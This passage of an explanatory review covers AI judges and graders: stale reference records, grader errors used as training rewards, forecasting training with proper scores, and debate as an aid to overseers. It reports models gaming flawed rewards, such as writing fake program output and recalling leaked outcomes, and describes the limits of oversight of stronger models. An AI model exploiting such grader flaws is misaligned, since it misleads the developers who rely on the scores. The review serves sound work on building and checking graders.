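Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record, although it saw the same two documents both times. The judges passed almost all of the missed citations without raising any problem. Deleting a second random set of links gave similar results, though half of those links were also in the first set. A record that stated nothing false also had this effect. When the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught only 6 of the 24, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none.

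When warned that the record omitted some replacements, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught about as many replacements as they had from the texts alone. Claude had lost fewer catches to begin with, and its improvement wasn't statistically significant. Labeling the line an unverified note had a similar effect on these three judges, but neither change helped Gemma much.

But false alarms returned after the warning. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed the record against the texts case by case would have had no reason to flag more decoys than before. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges mostly switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts. Some of these false alarms are debatable, because a new version of the same protocol had followed a few of the decoys, and a reader might well prefer the newer document.

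Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on the collection. With it, GPT-5.5 caught 58 percentage points more of these faults but also flagged 17 points more of the decoys. The warning therefore adds more catches than false alarms as long as citations of merely amended documents are less than 3.5 times as common as citations of documents whose replacement is missing from the record. If the record is nearly complete, few replacements are missing, and the false alarms could easily outnumber the catches.

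### What decides which source a judge follows?

The two studies' results may differ because the supplied information was more believable in one than in the other. "Bing Russell" is an absurd answer to a question about *The Jungle Book*, but "in force" is a believable status for almost any document. Graders resisted a reference most when they were sure it was wrong, and they rarely had reason to be sure the RFC record was wrong.

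The judges could have used their memory to check some of the RFCs. One deleted link concerned RFC 2821, the old standard for sending email, whose replacement by RFC 5321 in 2008 is widely documented. Gemini and Claude both recognized from the texts that RFC 2821 had been superseded, but passed it when the record listed it as in force. GPT-5.5 caught it in both cases. The judges probably know a document's status much less firmly than they know who Shere Khan is, so a line in a record is enough to override what they remember.

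Judges may also rely more on a ready-made answer than on evidence they have to interpret. The record gives the document's status in a few words, while the abstracts require a comparison. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges of news summaries. Showing a judge the original article helped, but adding a correct reference summary undid most of that benefit. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

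Ease of use can't be the whole explanation, because the warning about gaps didn't make the record's line any longer or less prominent. A source's apparent reliability must also matter, as it did when Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow outdated documents. Developers can influence whether a grader follows a source by stating what the source covers and, as in that study, when it stops applying.

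GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 fit a pattern in which older models rely too much on memory and newer ones rely too much on their sources. These results don't establish a trend, because no study here gave the same models both tests, and judging whether two answers match is a simpler task than deciding whether one document replaces another.

Following the reference isn't always desirable either, because answer keys go out of date and leave out valid answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked 624 answers that a grader had marked using only the references. The grader had wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The paper concludes that a grader can trust a match with the reference but needs independent facts when the reference doesn't settle whether an answer is correct.

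A developer can ask the grader for two outputs, one on whether the answer matches the reference and one on whether the reference looks wrong or outdated. The first can go into the score, and a person or a search system can follow up on the second. This works only if the grader reports the conflict. When Shah and colleagues added a code that models could use to flag a record that disagreed with the evidence, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults with deleted links, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none.

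### A stale grader as a reward signal

A grader's mistakes do more damage when developers use its verdicts to train another model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and the grader gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. As Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, explain, the training software then computes an *advantage* for each answer,

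Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes 20 differently worded answers to "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?", ten naming Shapiro and ten naming Wolf. The reference answer is Shapiro, but the grader's memorized answer is Wolf. On the random swaps in SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B passed 47% of answers that matched the reference and 77% of answers that matched its memorized answer. Suppose this grader passes answers at roughly the same rates.

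| Answer | Written | Passed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro (current) | 10 | 5 | −0.31 |
| Wolf (outdated) | 10 | 8 | +0.31 |

The mean reward is 13/20, or 0.65, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passed answer has an advantage of 0.73 and each failed answer −1.36, which gives the averages in the table. Training therefore pushes the model towards Wolf. If the model ends up always naming Wolf, the grader will pass 80% of the model's answers instead of 65%, while the model's true accuracy falls from 50% to zero. Developers who watch only the grader's score would think the training had worked.

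*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a general rule for such errors. Let J be the share of right answers that the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong and η sets the speed of learning, then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and replace correct ones when it is negative. In the example, J is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. GPT-4o's rates on the same SciQ swaps give a J of almost exactly zero, so a model trained on its rewards would learn nothing about which answer is current. GPT-5's rates give a J of +0.91, so the model would learn the new answer.

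These rates are for absurd references. On SciQ's plausible swaps, Qwen-2.5-72B passed 97% of the answers that matched the reference and 59% of those that matched its memory. J is then +0.38, and the average suggests that training would go in the right direction.

But the software computes advantages separately for each question, so the average J can be positive even when training on some questions favors outdated answers. Suppose the answers to 100 questions have changed, and the grader follows the reference on 70 of them and its memory on the other 30. Overall, J is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but on those 30 questions the model is rewarded only for outdated answers. If the grader instead passes both the old and the new answer to a question, every reward is the same and every advantage is zero, so that question doesn't train the model to stop giving the old answer.

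Egashira and colleagues studied such consistent errors by training two small models on arithmetic. Random errors in the rewards, at moderate rates, only delayed learning. When the grader consistently passed answers that were nearly right, it soon passed almost everything, and the models stopped improving. When it passed any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake program output, and their accuracy collapsed. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format did less harm, because the models learned to avoid the format. If a stale grader rejects "Shapiro", a model can't avoid the name in the same way and still give the correct answer.

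Developers can check for this problem before training. They can collect questions whose answers have recently changed, write several versions of the old and new answers, and measure how often the grader passes each. If it passes the old answer to a question more often than the new one, they should remove that question or grade it with software that matches names.

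## How can a judge learn from verdicts that arrive later?

Grading a judge's answer requires a reference answer, which new claims often don't have yet. Later events and studies settle many of these claims, and developers can then use the outcome as the label. For example, if a judge had estimated in April 2020 that hydroxychloroquine had a 30% chance of helping patients hospitalized with COVID-19, its developers could have scored that estimate in June, when the RECOVERY trial reported its results.

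This kind of training has two roles. The *predictor*, the model in training, receives only information available at time t and outputs the probability that a claim will turn out true. The *resolver* uses later evidence to record the outcome at time s. The training software then rewards the predictor according to how well its probability fits the outcome.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

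The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is ln p if the claim turns out true and ln(1 − p) if it turns out false. It is never positive, and higher is better.

Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of q. The judge's average Brier score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

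The last term doesn't depend on p, so the judge does best by stating p = q. The average log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also highest at p = q. Scores with this property are called *strictly proper*.

The table compares three judges on a group of claims, 70% of which turn out true. The last column shows the absolute difference between p and y, which is not a proper score.

| Judge's answer | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
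|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| "True", entered as 0.999 | 0.30 | −2.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

Both proper scores rate the judge that outputs 0.7 higher, while the plain distance rates the one that outputs "true" higher. Counting correct verdicts doesn't distinguish the two, because if 0.7 counts as "true", both are correct 70% of the time. The log score penalizes false certainty most. It is minus infinity when a judge gives 100% to a false claim, so researchers usually cap the probabilities.

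### Training on news that has since been settled

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, built their training data from dated news articles. Their software wrote each yes-or-no question using only articles published up to a cutoff date. Each question was about an event that later news would settle within days or weeks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved the questions from the later news without seeing the forecasts, and the researchers discarded any that it couldn't settle with high confidence.

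They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. The model reasoned through each question four times and ended each attempt with a probability. The reward was the log score of that probability, and training increased the likelihood of attempts that scored above the average of the four. They tested the model on 500 more generated questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, with forecasts dated from February 2025.

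The table compares the trained model with three baselines. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 21.8% | 0.243 | 17.3% |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 22.9% | 0.248 | 18.6% |
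| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 19.1% | 0.226 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 10.4% | 0.198 | 6.0% |

On Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size.

The starting point was low, though. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions end in "yes". If that also holds for these 293 questions, a forecaster that always predicts 30% would score 0.21, better than the untrained model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that most events in such questions don't happen.

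The follow-up, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with five different proper scores and tested it on 965 others. The best Brier score was 0.165, down from 0.186, and the lowest calibration error was 4.3%, down from 11.0%. But the model rated an event that happened above one that didn't 72.5% of the time before training, and only 75.1% at best afterward. The models mostly learned to state better-calibrated probabilities, and became only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

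The method also assumes that the model doesn't already know the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events came after Qwen's cutoff, but Alibaba has not published one. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3 models gave inconsistent cutoff dates when asked, so they tested only on events after the release of the weights in April 2025. By that standard, the outcomes of the *Future-as-Label* training questions could have been in the model's training text. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its proper-score training rewards honest forecasts, but the proof assumes that no outcomes leak. A model that remembers an outcome scores best by stating it with near certainty, so it learns to recall instead of weighing evidence. Qwen's poor scores before the *Future-as-Label* training suggest that it remembered few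 of the outcomes.

### How training can spoil a proper score

The training software described for stale graders divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the reward is a proper score, this can destroy the model's incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, the right probability is 0.7, and the model makes two forecasts, 0.65 and 0.75.

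| Outcome | How often | Advantage of 0.75 | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | +0.03 | +1 |
| False | 30% | −0.07 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the two forecasts are equally good on average, as they should be, because they are equally far from 0.7. The division makes training favor 0.75, and the same would happen at 0.8 and 0.9. Turtel and colleagues left it out for this reason. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Two possible causes are dividing by the standard deviation and memorizing the outcomes of repeated questions.

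Chandak and colleagues found a different problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that ask for a name or place instead of yes or no. The model gives an answer and the probability q that it is right. When the reward was based only on the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Under their version of the score, an attempt with an honest probability scores q² on average and "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains only 0.01. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raises that gain to 0.11, and after this change the model answered "Unknown" in about 4% of cases. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so exaggerating the probability still doesn't raise the average reward. A fact-checker that has to supply the correct figure could run into the same problem.

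### Teaching a model to notice later knowledge

Old claims are hard to use in this kind of training because their outcomes are often in a model's training data, and telling the model to ignore later information works poorly. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, trained models to criticize answers that use later information, such as a description of Twitter as of May 2015 that mentions Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022.

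A teacher model such as GPT-5.4 received a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer. It explained which facts came after the cutoff, then gave a verdict on whether the answer was allowed. The researchers then trained two Qwen2.5 models to write these critiques. For questions about single events, they set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event and varied the wording and position of the instruction. In the test, the models answered without writing a critique first.

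The table shows the results for the smaller Qwen model, with GPT-5.4 for comparison. The encyclopedia task is to describe a subject as of an earlier date.

| Method | Leaked answers, single events | Leaked claims, encyclopedia | Accurate claims, encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 21.8% | 26.8% | 60.0% |
| Training on target answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
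| Training on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4, instruction only | 22.3% | 13.3% | 81.4% |

The larger Qwen model's leakage fell from 69.8% to 5.8% on single events and from 23.3% to 11.8% on the encyclopedia task. The paper's headline reduction for the smaller model, 41.9 percentage points, is the average of a 76.0-point fall on one task and a 7.8-point fall on the other.

The near-perfect result on single events is hard to interpret because the measure counts any answer that matches the outcome as a leak. An honest forecaster would often be right the day before an event and be counted as leaking, while a model that refused every question would show zero leakage. The encyclopedia result is smaller but more convincing, since accuracy rose as leakage fell. When the researchers replaced the critiques with ones that checked only whether facts were true, leakage returned to 22.0%,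 so the improvement came from the attention to dates.

Later facts may influence an answer even when it doesn't mention them, as the results for reasoning models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* suggest. Developers who train a judge on old claims should therefore test it on claims settled after its cutoff.

### Adjusting caution as outcomes arrive

A judge's training may also stop fitting the claims it receives, for example when a pandemic begins. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method for models that return a set of possible answers. The method, *adaptive conformal inference*, adjusts the size of these sets without retraining the model. It is meant to keep the share of sets that miss the right answer at a target α.

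A judge could use it as follows. Its software records the probability that the judge gave to the correct label on past claims. At a working level of 10%, it drops a label from the set if the judge gives that label a lower probability than it gave the correct one on 90% of those claims. If both "true" and "false" remain, the judge leaves the claim open. After each outcome, the software updates the working level:

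αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. In this example, the target is 0.10 and γ is 0.05. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, which would change little in five steps.

| Claim | Working level | Correct label in the set? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | No | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | No | 0.015 |
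| 4 | 0.015 | No | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Yes | −0.025 |

Below zero, the set always contains both labels and can't miss. The judge therefore leaves six claims open, from the fifth to the tenth, before the level is back at zero. This is also why the method comes with a guarantee. After T claims, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.10, the gap between the actual and target miss rates is guaranteed to be at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 claims and 1.8 after 10,000, however the claims change. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. It kept misses near 10% through the 2008 financial crisis, which a fixed level failed to do.

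The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A judge could meet it while getting most claims about a new disease wrong, if it made few mistakes elsewhere. A judge could also meet the guarantee by leaving a large share of claims open, so developers need to count open claims too.

Delay weakens the guarantee further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) covers outcomes that arrive τ steps late, for which the rule becomes αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ). With a delay of five, the level for claim 6 depends on the result for claim 1, and the level for claim 7 on the result for claim 2. The process splits into five separate sequences, each updated with a fifth of the outcomes, and the bound becomes about five times looser.

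If a judge rules on 100 claims a day and learns each outcome 30 days later, τ is 3,000. With the same step size and starting level as before, the bound reaches 2 percentage points only after about 27 million claims, or more than 700 years. This is a worst case, and the share of misses would normally settle much sooner. El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with how long conditions persist. If the kinds of claims change every month and outcomes take six months, each update corrects for conditions that have passed. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well for one kind of changing data and less well for two others.

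Their analysis also assumes that every outcome arrives after the same delay. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that a system may be unable to track every open prediction, so some outcomes are lost. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves for a related method that late labels do no harm if the delay is unrelated to the outcomes. Factual claims are unlikely to meet this condition. A fake photograph may be exposed within hours, while a warning about a drug's side effects can take years to confirm, so the judge would adjust its caution mainly in response to hoaxes.

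### Claims that settle late, badly or never

Many scientific claims never get a clear verdict, so outcome-based training leaves them out. Developers can sometimes replace such a claim with a narrower question that will be settled, such as whether the next large trial of a drug will find fewer deaths. Replication attempts also provide late verdicts. According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), researchers' combined beliefs contain useful information about which findings will replicate, so a judge may be able to learn to predict replication results too. But a failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false.

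A single outcome is also weak evidence about a judge's reasoning. As *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes, a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. If the right probability is 0.7, a judge that answers 0.7 beats one that answers 0.6 by an average of only 0.01 per claim on the Brier score. The difference varies so much by chance from claim to claim that it takes about 340 claims to tell the two judges apart with reasonable confidence. Developers can instead reward good reasoning by scoring it against a list of criteria. This gives immediate feedback, but it again relies on a grader that may be wrong.

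Claims that settle quickly are not typical of the rest. Bosse and colleagues used news and company reports to generate 1,499 questions that would be settled within about three months. The twelve topics include regulation, court cases and hurricanes, but not medicine or basic science. Waiting longer would bring in slower claims, but by the time the results of a five-year trial are published, the model that made the forecast will be obsolete and its successors may have been trained on those results. Developers would have to train a model with an old data cutoff or rely on something like critique training.

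The resolver can also be wrong. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their automatic resolutions. Two gave the wrong answer, and two more should have declared the question void. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o settled 1,660 questions from the betting site Polymarket with 89.3% accuracy overall and 99.7% on sports. Accuracy was lower on questions that depended on timing or hard-to-find details.

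As with stale graders, consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. If the resolver flips 5% of labels at random, a judge that should say 99% learns to say about 94%. But a resolver that deferred to the World Health Organization in April 2020 would have marked airborne spread as false, and a proper score would have rewarded certainty that it was false. Developers can reduce this risk by waiting longer to resolve disputed claims and storing the source and date of each outcome, so they can correct the labels and retrain the judge.

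### Does skill on news carry over to science?

Chandak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. After training on news questions, their model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on two exam-style tests, one of them on hard science questions. These questions have known answers, so the result shows that the model became a better judge of its own knowledge, but not that it can weigh evidence on an open scientific claim.

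*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested that skill on hypotheses from three areas of biology. One type of hypothesis was that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain kind of cell. Models were given results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was supported. Claude Opus 5 rated a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one 75% of the time, but its Brier score was no better than that of a judge that always answers 50%. A version of Qwen3-30B trained on experimental outcomes did much better, ranking the supported hypothesis higher 82% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.177 (lower is better).

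When the researchers trained this model on two of the areas and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones did not. The calibration result may be partly due to the test's design, because exactly half the hypotheses in each area were true. A model that had learned to center its estimates on 50% would look well calibrated in all three areas.

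Knowing a lot of science isn't enough to forecast it reliably either. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about research published after their cutoffs. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when it picked which of four technical approaches had worked, but only 49% of the time when it predicted whether a described advance would happen. The second task may have been hard partly because some of the advances that didn't happen were written by altering a detail of a real finding.

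None of these experiments trained a model on news and then tested it on disputed scientific claims. A judge trained this way would most likely become less overconfident but no better at recognizing which claims will hold up. Developers of a medical judge should therefore train it on settled medical claims, even if there are fewer of them and they take longer to settle than claims in the news.

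## Can debate help an overseer judge claims that are still disputed?

An overseer may have to reward an answer during a training run, or decide whether a new model is safe to release, before outcomes reveal the correct verdict. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call such tasks *hard to supervise*. These tasks have no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors when judging them.

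Later evidence usually corrects such errors. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, but gave it up after experiments and Einstein's theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety decisions can't depend on later correction, because a developer with a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

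Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to help an overseer that knows less than the models it oversees. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge decides who is right. Proponents hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one side. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the side so that the model argues for the correct answer about half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model chooses the side.

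### COVID-19 claims with accepted answers

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence. GPT-4o then presented three rounds of argument, during which the judge could ask questions, and the judge gave a final verdict. The researchers analyzed 448 sessions of each method.

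| Judges | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper reports the largest benefit for judges with mainstream views, whose final scores were 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for skeptics. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate relative to their own first verdicts. The mainstream group's 15.2-point difference is so large because consultancy lowered that group's scores, and the skeptics' 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

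Consultancy did badly because the human judges tended to believe the consultant. We calculate from the study's detailed results that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If judges trusted every consultant this much, a consultant that was right about 70% of the time would produce the same accuracy as the debates. A model that gives its honest opinion may well be right more often than that, so the standard comparison probably makes debate look more useful than it is.

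Debate also improved calibration. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). But a judge who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so the judges were much too confident even after a debate.

The researchers then replaced the human judges with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers gave it *personas*, which described the human judges' age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. It reached 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. It is unclear why personas helped this much. GPT-4o's training data also includes material from after the early pandemic research behind such claims, so it may have known some of the answers without a debate.

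Experts had checked the label of every claim in the experiment against journal articles, and the researchers filtered out claims whose truth depended heavily on time. They gave the debaters relevant sources to quote. The experiment therefore tested whether debate can lead a judge to an answer that experts already accept. It did not test claims like the one about airborne spread in March 2020, for which the right verdict was "not enough evidence". The judges could not have given that verdict, because they could answer only true or false.

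### When does a critic help?

The judge's job is closer to an overseer's in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model, the *proposer*, answers a problem and defends its answer. A second copy of that model, the *critic*, decides whether it agrees with the answer and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that software can check.

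The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1. The last two columns come from a review of the judge's correct verdicts and show how often it worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
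| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The last two judges mostly summarized what the critic had told them, and their critics had no clear advantage over them. Because the same two pairings lacked both a clearly better critic and a judge that checked objections, the experiment can't show which matters more.

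Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, they did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters in training, where each approval of a wrong answer rewards the reasoning that produced it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and dropping the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings.

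Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic beats the judge before using debate. That check requires questions with known answers, so for disputed claims, developers would have to run it on settled claims from the same field and assume that the result also holds for the disputed ones. The judge would also have a harder time verifying the critic's points. It can trace a program by hand to see whether the critic's counterexample breaks it, but it can't rerun a clinical trial to see whether a critic is right about a hidden flaw.

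### People who trust the model they are checking

A judge usually knows which answer the model under review prefers, and this can bias the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an OpenAI chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the chatbot had answered exactly one of each person's four questions wrongly.

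People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% with the chatbot's help. The chatbot alone got 75%, so people would have done better by copying its answers. With its help, they were right on 72 (38%) of the 192 questions it got wrong. This implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions it got right. These figures are close to the 37% and 84% in the COVID-19 consultancy sessions, though the two studies used different questions and people.

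Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. They did better than the others on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but this improvement was not significant, and their stated probabilities were less accurate (a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329). They moved less towards the chatbot's answer in general, and the study found no significant evidence that they were better at telling when to trust it.

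In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people assisted by a chatbot had outperformed both unassisted people and the chatbot alone. They found that this result probably depended partly on people knowing facts that the model lacked. Human overseers will have this advantage less often as models improve, and they have little of it on questions nobody has answered.

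### Judging research before anyone has done it

Research proposals are a good test of judgment on open questions, because nobody knows a study's results before running it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

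The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper attributes a rise in agreement from 53% to 68% to discussion combined with keeping only the strongly confident judgments. Without that filter, discussion did not raise agreement. Discussion seems to have corrected some errors, such as misread proposals, but not to have given the two pairs a shared view of which research was better. The groups are small, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

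Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so almost all of the models were indistinguishable from guessing.

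Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The comparison favored the researchers in one way, because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reply defending the test accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. One reader asked whether debate between models would close the gap, but the study did not test this. Even if debate closed the gap, the labels record what researchers prefer, so a judge that matched them perfectly could still favor projects that fail.

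*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) uses later events as the label instead. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature as it stood in 2025, and the researchers compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the scientific communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Publication is an imperfect label too, since scientists can spend a year on a poor idea, but it doesn't depend on a panel's guesses.

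Models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments on an AI research problem, another program runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. *TasteVal* tested a different model and skill from *TASTE*, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that an overseer should ask for an experiment, when one is feasible, instead of another round of argument.

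### What debate can't supply

A judge's average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the judge's probability and q is the probability that the evidence justifies. Debate can reduce the first term by showing the judge evidence or reasoning that it had missed, but it can't reduce the second, which comes from what nobody knows yet. For example, if the evidence justifies a probability of 70% and an undecided judge gives 50%, the judge's average score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A perfect debate would improve it to 0.21, while a new trial that moved the justified probability to either 95% or 5% would improve it to about 0.05.

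This helps explain why debate can work well on code. A program and its specification already determine whether the program is correct, so q is 0 or 1 and the second term is zero. A good enough argument could settle the question. The COVID-19 claims were similar, because the debaters had sources and experts had agreed on the answers.

The formula separates existing from missing evidence too sharply. A judge can learn a great deal from a debater who finds a neglected study or combines two known results in a new way. In the March 2020 dispute over whether COVID-19 was airborne, a debater could have cited the laboratory finding that the virus stayed infectious in aerosols. The judge should then have moved from the official denial to "not enough evidence", which would have been an improvement. But no argument could have established how often people caught the virus through the air.

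Debate can also show what evidence is missing. If one side argues that a drug's apparent benefit comes from healthier patients choosing to take it, both sides should accept that a randomized trial would test this. An overseer could ask the debaters what result would change their minds, then have someone look for it.

It is harder to judge how strongly several pieces of evidence together support a claim. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and five studies each report a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the studies are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and the probability rises to 96%. If all five rely on the same faulty measurement, they count as roughly one study, and the probability rises to only about 25%. Most real cases fall in between.

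Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate offers no good solution to this problem. One debater can point out that the studies share a method, and the other can reply that their errors overlap only partly. The judge then has to estimate the overlap without any single fact to check. Two debaters built from the same model may also share a mistaken assumption, which neither will challenge.

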